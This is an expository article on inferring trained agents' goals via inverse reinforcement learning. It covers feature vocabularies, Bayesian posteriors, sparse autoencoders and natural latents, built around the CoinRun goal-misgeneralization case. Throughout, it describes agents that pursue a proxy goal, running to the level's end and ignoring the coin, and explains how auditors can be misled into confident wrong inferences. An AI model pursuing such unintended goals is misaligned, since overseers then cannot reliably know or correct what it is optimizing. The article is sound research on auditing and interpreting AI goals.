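# When an investigator's features do not match a trained agent's own concepts

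## Inferring an agent's goal from a list of features

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level in the video game CoinRun. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. An investigator whose list of features contains only "coin" cannot describe what the agent was doing.

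In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the goal it was trained for. An investigator trying to infer the agent's goal from its behavior can fail for a different reason. Inference methods usually start from a list of properties that a person chose, but a neural network forms its own distinctions during training, and these may not match the listed properties.

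### Policies, rewards and the inverse problem

The standard description of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function assigns each state a number, higher for better states. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for a policy that maximizes discounted reward.

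Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would make an agent's observed behavior reasonable. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave early algorithms for the problem and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero in every state is always among them, because every action is then equally good.

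How much this matters depends on what the investigator wants. An engineer who wants a robot to drive as well as a human demonstrator can use any reward function that produces a good policy. Someone who wants to know what goal a trained network is pursuing needs the reward function itself, and much of the classic theory does not guarantee that it can be recovered.

### Rewards as weighted sums

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

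R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describes state s, and w is an unknown list of k weights. In the driving example, one feature records whether the car has just collided with another, and another records whether it is in the middle lane. The list φ is the investigator's feature vocabulary. The reward hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that some choice of w can produce, and the method can consider only these.

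Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] is the expected discounted total of each feature along the agent's path. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's. Such a policy performs within ε of the expert under any weights they allow. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward.

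By the same formula, two policies with equal feature totals have equal value under every possible w, so a short list can fail to distinguish different behaviors. If the list contains only "coin", an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level and an agent that never leaves the start both have a total of zero, so they have equal value whatever the weights.

Abbeel and Ng considered rewards outside the span of the features. If the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a leftover term, their algorithm's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest value of that term. This bound is reassuring when the list of features is nearly right. But if the agent's goal is the end of the level and the list holds only "coin", the leftover term is as large as the reward itself, and the bound guarantees nothing useful.

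### The Bayesian form

Since behavior rarely singles out one reward, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability for each candidate:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) P(R)

The prior P(R) expresses what the investigator believed beforehand. For instance, one might expect most states to carry almost no reward, or expect a few goal states to carry a great deal. The likelihood P(behavior | R) requires a model of how an agent with reward R would act. Ramachandran and Amir used a rule of the Boltzmann type:

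P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The parameter β, which they wrote as α, measures how rational the agent is. Suppose the agent has two actions, with Q-values of 1 and 0. With β = 0 it picks the better action half the time, with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 about 99%. Because they assumed the policy does not change over time, the likelihood of a record of behavior is the product of the probabilities of its individual actions.

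A toy version of CoinRun illustrates the rule. An agent passes three forks, each with one branch leading to a coin and the other toward the end of the level. The candidate goals are "coin" and "end", which are equally probable initially. A branch is worth 1 if it leads to the candidate goal and 0 otherwise, and β is 2. At each fork, taking the branch toward the end is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under "end" as under "coin". If the agent takes that branch all three times, the ratio is about 403, and "end" has a probability of 99.75%. If instead the coin always lies at the end of the level, the same branch leads to both goals at every fork, so the odds stay even however long the investigator watches.

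### The features come before the data

If "end" is not on the list, its prior probability is zero. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so no number of forks can raise it, and the remaining candidates share all the probability. The choice of φ therefore determines, before any observation, which answers are possible.

This was reasonable in the field's early applications. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) recounts that early work relied on hand-engineered features that researchers already knew were relevant to the reward. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian goal inference has typically worked with a finite set of goals or with simple symbolic ones. That paper widens the space to open-ended Python programs over a description of the objects in a scene, but someone has still decided what counts as an object.

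The restriction also applies to trained agents. Langosco and colleagues defined a posterior over such an agent's objectives and tested the definition in a small gridworld. They used one candidate reward per accessible square, worth 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere, so the set included "reach this corner" but not "stay near any wall." They acknowledged that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

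Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to language models. Their reward is also linear, but φ comes from a fixed, pre-trained encoder that turns text into numbers. They treat a narrowing posterior as a sign of falling ambiguity and a widening one as a warning that the data conflict or the reward is misspecified. The warning is useful, but a narrowing posterior reflects only less uncertainty about the weights, and it can settle on the best available weighting even when none of the features captures the goal.

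An investigator can also build φ from the agent's own internals. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for gpt-oss-20b, a language model navigating a grid with a key and a locked door. They described each state by the model's average internal numbers for that state, made the state's value linear in them, and fitted the weights with the Boltzmann rule at β = 1. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before the model had reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. These modest results could be due to the features, the linear form, the choice to compare only the next square, or the randomness with which the model picked its moves.

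### Activations, directions and superposition

The internal numbers in that experiment are activations, the values a network computes for a given input on the way to its output. A layer with n units produces n activations, which one can picture as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature direction is an arrow in that space. To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies each activation by the arrow's matching coordinate and adds the products.

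Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

In superposition, two units can represent three features, for example along three directions at equal angles in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, they interfere with each other, and both readings fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are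 active at once.

Finding a direction in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. For inferring goals, a learned concept is a distinction that the activations track and that behavior depends on, whether or not humans have a word for it. Okcu and colleagues found that their model often represented relevant information more reliably than it acted on it. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and chose to go that way anyway.

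### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on a network's activations to pull overlapping features apart. In the notation of Leask and colleagues, an encoder turns the activations x into a longer list f, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ keeps the entries of f from going negative and leaves most of them at zero. Each entry of f is one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make a loss small:

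L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that rises as f becomes less sparse, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from many partly active units, and the training loss would not encourage those units to take on separate meanings. Some versions add an auxiliary term, for example to revive units that never become active.

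The three directions above can serve as a dictionary, used in both the encoder and the decoder with offsets of zero. Let S be the sum of the entries of f, and let λ be 0.1. For the activations x = (2, 0.3), the readings are 2, −0.74 and −1.26, so f = (2, 0, 0) and the rebuilt vector is (2, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.3² = 0.09, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.29. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Training repeats this calculation over a large collection of activations and adjusts the dictionary to lower the average loss.

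Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 units on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 activations per layer at each position in the text. Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it. For goal inference, f(x) can replace the hand-written φ(s). The SAE features then serve as the reward basis, the set of features whose weighted sums make up the candidate rewards. Researchers disagree about whether the dictionary is unique.

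### Three forms of mismatch

A mismatch exists when an agent's behavior depends on its learned concepts and no weighting of the investigator's features reproduces a reward defined over those concepts. There are three kinds of mismatch, and each needs a different repair.

**The concept is absent from the list.** In the CoinRun case, this happens when "coin" is the only entry. Adding "end of the level" fixes the list, but it is harder to know that this is the missing entry, because the posterior covers only the hypotheses already included.

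**The listed concept has different boundaries from the agent's.** An investigator who has added "end of the level" to the list may still be wrong about what the agent responds to, because an agent that moves toward any tall, left-facing wall would behave the same way on most levels. In a less visible example, Bou and colleagues trained their less toxic language model using the score of an automatic toxicity classifier. An auditor who lists "toxic" in the sense human readers use has a suitable feature, but the classifier and human readers will disagree about some texts, and training rewarded the model for following the classifier. This mismatch is easy to overlook because the auditor would infer a large weight on "toxic", which would look like a success.

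**A short list of features cannot express the goal.** Ramachandran and Amir describe an adventure game in which a locked door stops mattering once the player has picked up the treasure. A weighted sum of "door locked" and "treasure taken" cannot express this, because a locked door adds the same amount to the sum before and after the treasure is taken. The investigator can add the feature "door locked and treasure not yet taken", but even twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations of values. A list with one feature per state can express any reward over those states, but it is a lookup table and gives no prediction for a state that nobody has observed. That might be tolerable in Okcu and colleagues' grid, which has 142 valid states, but such a table is useless in CoinRun, where a program generates new levels without end.

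Researchers have responded to the mismatch in four ways. Some keep the human list and extend it when behavior shows something is missing. Others expect capable networks to learn much the same concepts as humans, in which case a careful list would mostly be adequate. Those who expect the concepts to differ look for a translation between human terms and the agent's ontology, the set of entities and distinctions it uses to model the world. Interpretability researchers prefer to take the reward features from the network's own activations, using sparse autoencoders or similar tools. It is also uncertain whether networks store goals as features at all. If they do not, even a perfect dictionary of features would not include the goal.

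## What a missing concept does to the inferred goal, and repairs from behavior

An example with a single decision shows what happens when an investigator's list omits the feature that matters. An agent stands in a corridor and goes either left or right. It values only reaching the right end, with weight 4. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it goes right with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%.

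In training, the coin always lies at the right end. An investigator whose only feature is "coin" finds that a coin weight of 4 best explains the agent's choices. The loss for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats, and lower is better. Here the average loss is 0.090 nats per choice. No model could do better on average, because the remaining loss comes from the agent's own randomness.

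Now the investigator adds equally many trials with the coin at the left end, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. The agent still goes right 98.2% of the time. Across all the trials, it goes toward the coin exactly half the time, so the best coin weight falls to 0. The model then gives each direction a probability of 50%, as if the agent were indifferent, and the loss rises to 0.693 nats.

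The weight of 0 is correct, since the agent does not care about the coin. But concluding that the agent cares about nothing is a mistake, because that would follow only if the list of features were complete.

Adding "right end" to the list does not solve the problem by itself. In the training trials, the coin is always at the right end, so the agent's choices depend only on the sum of the two weights, which must be 4. A coin weight of 4 and an end weight of 0 fit as well as the reverse, and so do 10 and −6. When the coin is on the left, the choices depend on the end weight minus the coin weight. This difference must also be 4, so the coin weight is 0 and the end weight is 4.

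| Features on the list | Trials | Best-fitting weights | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin always on the right | Coin 4 | 0.090 |
| Coin | Coin on the left in half | Coin 0 | 0.693 |
| Coin, right end | Coin always on the right | Any pair that sums to 4 | 0.090 |
| Coin, right end | Coin on the left in half | Coin 0, right end 4 | 0.090 |

### The nearest wrong hypothesis

Keeping a probability for every candidate weight does not protect a Bayesian investigator against this error, because the posterior compares the candidates only with each other. Over many choices, the posterior favors the candidate with the lowest average loss by an ever larger factor, whether or not that candidate is true.

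In the mixed trials, coin weights of 0 and 1 have average losses of 0.693 and 0.813 nats, so after 100 choices the odds have typically shifted toward 0 by a factor of more than 160,000. If the investigator starts with a broad prior over all weights, the standard deviation of the posterior is about 2/√n after n choices, or 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. The investigator becomes very sure of a model that predicts the agent no better than chance. Bou and colleagues track the narrowing of the posterior in their audits, but that measure would not reveal this problem.

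The general result is that when the hypothesis space omits the truth, the posterior settles on the hypothesis nearest to it. "Nearest" means the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from using that hypothesis in place of the true one. In the corridor, the divergence is 0.693 − 0.090 = 0.603 nats per choice. (If several hypotheses are equally near, the posterior need not settle on one of them.)

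The nearest hypothesis also depends on the mix of situations in the data. If the coin is on the left in only a tenth of the same agent's trials, the best coin weight is about 2.05. The agent then looks like a somewhat unreliable coin collector, and the model predicts that it will go left about 89% of the time when the coin is there. It actually does so 1.8% of the time.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

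The two-feature list could express the right answer, but the training trials were not enough to identify it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this happens.

Representational unidentifiability arises when different rewards produce the same optimal behavior in every possible environment. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to the reward of every state, does not change what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh treat such differences as a choice of units, like dollars and cents, and rescale every reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They also count the constant reward as a case of representational unidentifiability, since no experiment can rule it out.

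Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would produce different behavior in some environment, but the investigator has not observed the agent there. The corridor with the coin always on the right is one example. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. It might value only x, or it might also place a smaller value on a square y along the way. By moving the walls, the investigator can learn that the agent values y, and that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 away.

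Amin and Singh prove that an investigator who can build any environment needs few experiments. The investigator first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. The investigator then compares every other state with a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 1,024 states and a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure takes about 10 rounds to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the gambles.

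Most investigators have less control than that. In a simulation, Amin and Singh limited themselves to placing walls in a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best of the many single-maze estimates they tried still had an error above 5. They therefore recommend choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. Most work in the field had instead inferred rewards from behavior in one fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

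These results assume a separate reward for each state, so no feature can be missing. An investigator with a short list of features can still use new environments to expose a poor fit, as the trials with the coin on the left did, but if the list contains only "coin", the investigator cannot add "right end" just by testing in more environments.

### Wrong assumptions about how the agent acts

An investigator with the right features can also be wrong about how the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors of this kind are harmless by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

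An investigator who assumes perfectly optimal behavior can tolerate no error in that assumption under either standard. The Boltzmann rule still yields the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It also preserves the full ranking if the investigator is wrong only about β. However, none of the standard rules can guarantee even the right optimal policies if the investigator has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the state.

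The discount factor determines how much reward a long journey implies. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go to a coin one step away or a gem five steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gem must be worth 1.52 times as much as the coin. With 0.99, it need only be worth 1.04 times as much. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. They also caution that their standards require an exact match, and that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies.

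Skalse and Abate show that their results are largely unchanged when the reward must be a weighted sum of listed features. Those results do not cover a missing feature, because their definition of robustness requires that the investigator's model could have produced the observed behavior. For example, no weight on the coin can produce an agent that goes right wherever the coin is. A missing feature is therefore a separate error from a wrong behavioral rule, but the two can be hard to distinguish in practice because both can make an agent seem more random than it is.

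### The case for repairing the list

We can read the corridor example more optimistically. The investigator began with a bad list of features, ran a new kind of trial, saw the fit get much worse, and fixed it by adding one feature. If this works in general, investigators can start with a wrong list and correct it using new kinds of trials.

Trained agents are unusually good subjects for this approach. An investigator can place copies of the agent in any situation the simulator allows, repeat the trial easily and often read the probability of each action directly. This isn't possible with a person or an animal. Relying on behavior is also defensible in principle. Amin and Singh count two candidate rewards as the same if they lead to the same behavior in every environment, and it is not obvious what an investigator loses by ignoring the difference. A short list of features that fits the behavior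 is also useful, because people can read it and use it to predict behavior in new situations from little data.

To repair a list, the investigator has to notice that something is missing and then find out what it is. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues address the first step in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They infer β together with the weights, whereas most earlier methods fixed β in advance. If β is low for every weighting, no weighting makes the behavior look purposeful, and the list is probably inadequate.

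Multiplying all the weights by 2 has the same effect as doubling β, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and uses β to represent the strength of the preference. In the corridor, the coin weight can then only be +1 or −1. The training trials give +1 with β = 4. In the mixed trials, the best-fitting β is 0 whichever sign the weight has, which would alert the investigator to a problem.

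Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people and a seven-joint robot arm. The participants guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's list of features contained the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance from the laptop. The researchers approximated the set of possible movements with 1,500 sampled trajectories and computed a joint posterior over the weights and β.

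They first asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was on the list. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β and the correct weighting. They then asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list. The posterior spread out over all the weightings and concentrated on the lowest values of β, as intended.

The method had trouble when the researchers changed the starting position. Participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took a short path, and their demonstrations produced a low β. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, confidence remained low, although the laptop hypothesis had a slight advantage.

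As in the corridor problem, a listed feature that coincides with the missing one explains the behavior, so β stays high and the investigator gets no warning that a feature is missing. Diverse paths helped in the robot experiment because the two features differed in some of them. When agents are trained where the intended goal and a proxy always coincide, the investigator sees no such differences until someone changes the environment.

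There were also false alarms, in which single demonstrations gave no clear answer even though the relevant feature was on the list. This happened because participants asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the feature rewarded dropping it to the tabletop immediately. All 12 demonstrations together did identify the feature.

A second group of 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot either learned from every push with a fixed β or discounted pushes that its features could not explain. When the relevant feature was missing, discounting led to significantly smaller errors in the robot's final behavior (p = 0.001). When the feature was included, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with discounting, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at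 understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a low β can keep the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not supply the missing feature.

Low β is ambiguous in any case, since an agent may really behave randomly, as Okcu and colleagues' language model may partly have done.

### Finding the missing feature

Once a robot has detected a gap, it can ask the person to fill it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, have the robot request "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The feature should decrease along the whole path, so each trace provides many comparisons. A trace with 11 positions gives 55 ordered pairs. A neural network φ then learns to assign higher values to earlier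 positions, using the rule

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The robot adds the learned feature to its list and returns to the correction it could not explain before. In experiments with a physical arm that started with some of the features, the resulting reward generalized better than one learned by a deep network from the raw state and the known features. When people taught all the features from scratch, the method still outperformed the deep network most of the time, although the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

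The method depends on a person who knows which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption because the person has just intervened to correct something. A trained game-playing network cannot give feature traces for its own concepts. The investigator could make traces for "end of the level", but only after guessing that this was the concept to teach.

Other researchers have tried to build the missing features automatically. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a large collection of simple components and combine the relevant ones with logical "and". In a highway simulation, the components describe things like speed, lane and nearby police cars. A driver who speeds except near the police is hard to describe with a weighted sum of these components, but easy with a feature such as "fast and near a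 police car".

Their algorithm mispredicted 22.9% of the choices of a law-abiding expert driver. Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method, which used only weighted sums of the supplied features, mispredicted 27.0% and 38.6%. The driving differed more than the error rates did. The expert's average speed was 2.41 on the simulator's scale, compared with 2.31 with the constructed features and about 1.06 with the two linear methods.

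A method can score well on one measure and still infer the wrong goal. Levine and colleagues also tested a competing method that builds features by training classifiers, and gave it a relevant speed feature at the start. The method matched the law-abiding expert's average speed exactly and mispredicted only 24.1% of the expert's choices. But in the videos, the car sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert did not do.

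Feature construction works well when the list has the right components but lacks the needed combination, as in the earlier example of a locked door that matters only until the player has the treasure. It is less useful when a component is missing, because no combination of "coin" with itself produces "right end". Levine and colleagues state that the constructed features carry over to new environments only where the components are well defined. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a Bayesian version of the approach but also builds its features from predefined components. The program search in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* has the same limit.

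### Dropping the list

A more radical repair is to let the reward be almost any function of the features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and learns how relevant each feature is at the same time. The usual assumption is that states with similar features have similar rewards. A common measure of the correlation between two rewards is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the states' features in suitable units. If behavior has established that one state has a reward of 4, the predicted reward is about 2.4 for a state at distance 1 and only about 0.04 for a state at distance 3. Far from states with known rewards, the prediction returns to the prior mean of zero, with high uncertainty.

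That uncertainty is useful, but it covers only differences that the features record. If the list contains only "coin", the right end without a coin and the left end without a coin have identical features. The distance between them is zero, so the process must give them the same reward, and a neural network with the same input would have to as well. Bobu and colleagues make the general point that the choice of features limits which rewards a method can learn, however powerful the function that combines those features.

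The function therefore needs richer input. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) stack several Gaussian processes so that the first layers learn new features from the supplied ones. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated driving and other benchmarks. Deep IRL methods go further and train a neural network to compute the reward, sometimes directly from the raw state. A network that receives the agent's position can compute "right end" even if no one thought to include it as a feature.

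This gives the investigator a better test for a missing feature than β alone. In the mixed corridor trials, the coin-only model has a loss of 0.693 nats, while a flexible model with access to the agent's position can reach 0.090. If the agent were indifferent, the flexible model could do no better than 0.693. A large gap between the two losses is therefore evidence of a missing feature rather than an indifferent agent, at least when there is enough data to rule out overfitting.

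However, flexibility makes the reward less certain in situations the investigator has not observed. Suppose the corridor model has a free number for each of four outcomes, which are reaching either end with or without a coin there. To fit the training trials, the right end with a coin must be worth 4 more than the left end without one. To fit the trials with the coin on the left, the right end without a coin must be worth 4 more than the left end with one. This model fits every observed choice as well as the true reward does.

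If the coin is removed, the agent must choose between the two ends, and neither condition provides information about the difference between them. The flexible model allows the agent to go left, go right or be indifferent. The list with "coin" and "right end" correctly predicts that the agent will go right 98.2% of the time, but only because it assumes that the right end contributes the same amount with or without a coin.

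Unlike a lookup table, a deep network will produce some prediction for the empty corridor, but that prediction comes from the network's architecture and training as much as from the agent's behavior. Bobu and colleagues describe the same problem in robotics. When a person moves a cup around a laptop, a flexible reward could explain the movement as a preference for keeping the cup upright or for curved paths. Only a large and varied set of demonstrations can rule out such explanations, and far from those demonstrations the learned reward may lead to unintended behavior. Richer inputs therefore require the investigator to test more situations. They also make gaps harder to detect because, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in their work on β, a more expressive set of hypotheses can explain almost any single demonstration.

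According to *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a reward learned as a function of features, unlike a separate number for each state, can transfer between scenarios that share those features. But the reward's structure must be chosen or learned, and *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) describes the literature on learning compact reward structures automatically as limited.

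The investigator also has to interpret a deep reward model. The corridor's four numbers are easy to read, but a network that takes in whole images from CoinRun may have millions of parameters and no unit labeled "end of the level". It forms its own concepts while learning to reproduce the agent's choices, and these may not match the investigator's concepts or the agent's. An investigator willing to examine a network's internals might reasonably start with the agent's own activations.

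## The case that humans and networks arrive at the same concepts

If an agent's concepts are close to our own, an investigator may not need to examine its activations. The investigator could write the list of features in ordinary human terms and correct it by observing the agent's behavior, without worrying that the agent responds to something no person would think of. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth made a case for expecting the concepts to be this close.

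The hypothesis has three parts. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from the system. Human-compatibility means that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that many kinds of learners, including neural networks, learn approximately the same summaries.

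Wentworth's examples come from physics. In a box of bouncing balls, a tiny uncertainty about the starting positions grows until nobody can predict where the balls are, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Those three numbers are all an observer can usefully keep track of. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox depends on a single number, its angle of rotation. A person or network with limited capacity does well to keep such numbers and drop the rest.

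If the hypothesis is right, it solves part of the investigator's problem, because people already have words for any concept missing from the investigator's list. The CoinRun agent is consistent with this, since "end of the level" is an ordinary human concept. An investigator who listed only "coin" could have named the right answer but did not think to include it. Convergence makes the search for a missing concept more promising, but people have names for many thousands of things, and convergence does not narrow them down to the few that a particular agent pursues.

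Wentworth describes the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and in 2021 he thought the tools to test it did not yet exist. He proposed simulating physical systems in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether people and trained networks use the same summaries. The hypothesis is loose because it only claims that "a wide variety" of learners will agree. A single network with strange concepts would not refute it, but an investigator studying that network could still fail to understand it.

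### A theorem about translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take up a narrower question that mathematics can settle. Two learners, Alice and Bob, have each built a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the probability of every combination of two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain these observables with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. The question is when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

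The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows the bias of a die learns nothing about the next roll from the last one, so the bias mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners' latent variables mediate between the observables in the same way, since a good model should explain why the observables are related.

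Redundancy means that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals the color.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature nearly does for two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. Measurements in either region give nearly the same temperature, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

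The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the observables and a latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

To see why, suppose Λ has some fixed value and Λ′ could still be either "red" or "blue", with red having probability p. We can read Λ′ from X₁ or from X₂, and by redundancy the two readings always agree. By mediation, the readings are independent given Λ, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.9, they agree only 82% of the time. Since they must always agree, p has to be 0 or 1, which means Λ determines the color.

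If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator by assumption. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. He can also use X₂. For his latent to determine hers in both cases, hers must be a function of each observable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

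Real systems rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Let ε_med be the error in mediation, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which mediation holds. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of the observables. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, for someone who knows Λ. The factor of 2 arises because the proof reads Λ′ once from each observable, and each reading can add an error of ε_red.

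### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times to get X₁, then another 1,000 times to get X₂. The bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂.

The bias is also close to redundant, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it quite precisely. If 600 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, Carol estimates a bias of 0.6. The standard error of such an estimate is √(p(1 − p)/1000), where p is the bias, so it is at most 0.016.

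To get an error in bits, Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to the median flip, which is heads when most of the flips in a batch are heads. With a bias of 0.6, both batches will almost certainly have the same median. But with a bias of 0.51, each batch has a median of heads only about three-quarters of the time, so the two medians often differ. Averaged over all possible biases, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip.

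Since the mediation error is zero, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, well below this limit.

This translation works in only one direction, because the bias nearly determines the median, but we can infer little about the bias from the median except which side of one half it is probably on. The median is also not a mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that both batches are mostly heads does not explain why the counts are so close.

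### From translatable concepts to goals

The direction of translation matters for inferring rewards. If a feature on the investigator's list is a natural latent, the theorem implies that the investigator could in principle compute it from the agent's latents. But a feature list fails when the agent's concept is not a function of the listed features. Ruling out that failure requires translating in the opposite direction, from the listed features to the agent's concept. For that, the agent's concept would have to be natural, and the investigator's list would have to mediate between the observables.

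In the coin example, an agent might use the complete record of the first batch of flips as its latent. The record is a valid mediator and gives a good estimate of the bias, so the agent and the investigator can translate "bias" almost perfectly. But if the agent values heads in the first ten flips, an investigator whose list contains only the bias can't express that goal. Knowing that the coin is fair still leaves a standard deviation of about 1.6 in the number of heads in ten flips.

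Two properties of natural latents give some reason to expect networks to represent them anyway. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to use it. It also contains everything that is redundant across the observables, so a system that cannot rely on any single input will tend to track it. They offer this as an intuition, and the theorem does not establish it. The argument is also about what a network needs to represent to predict well, whereas a goal depends on what training rewarded.

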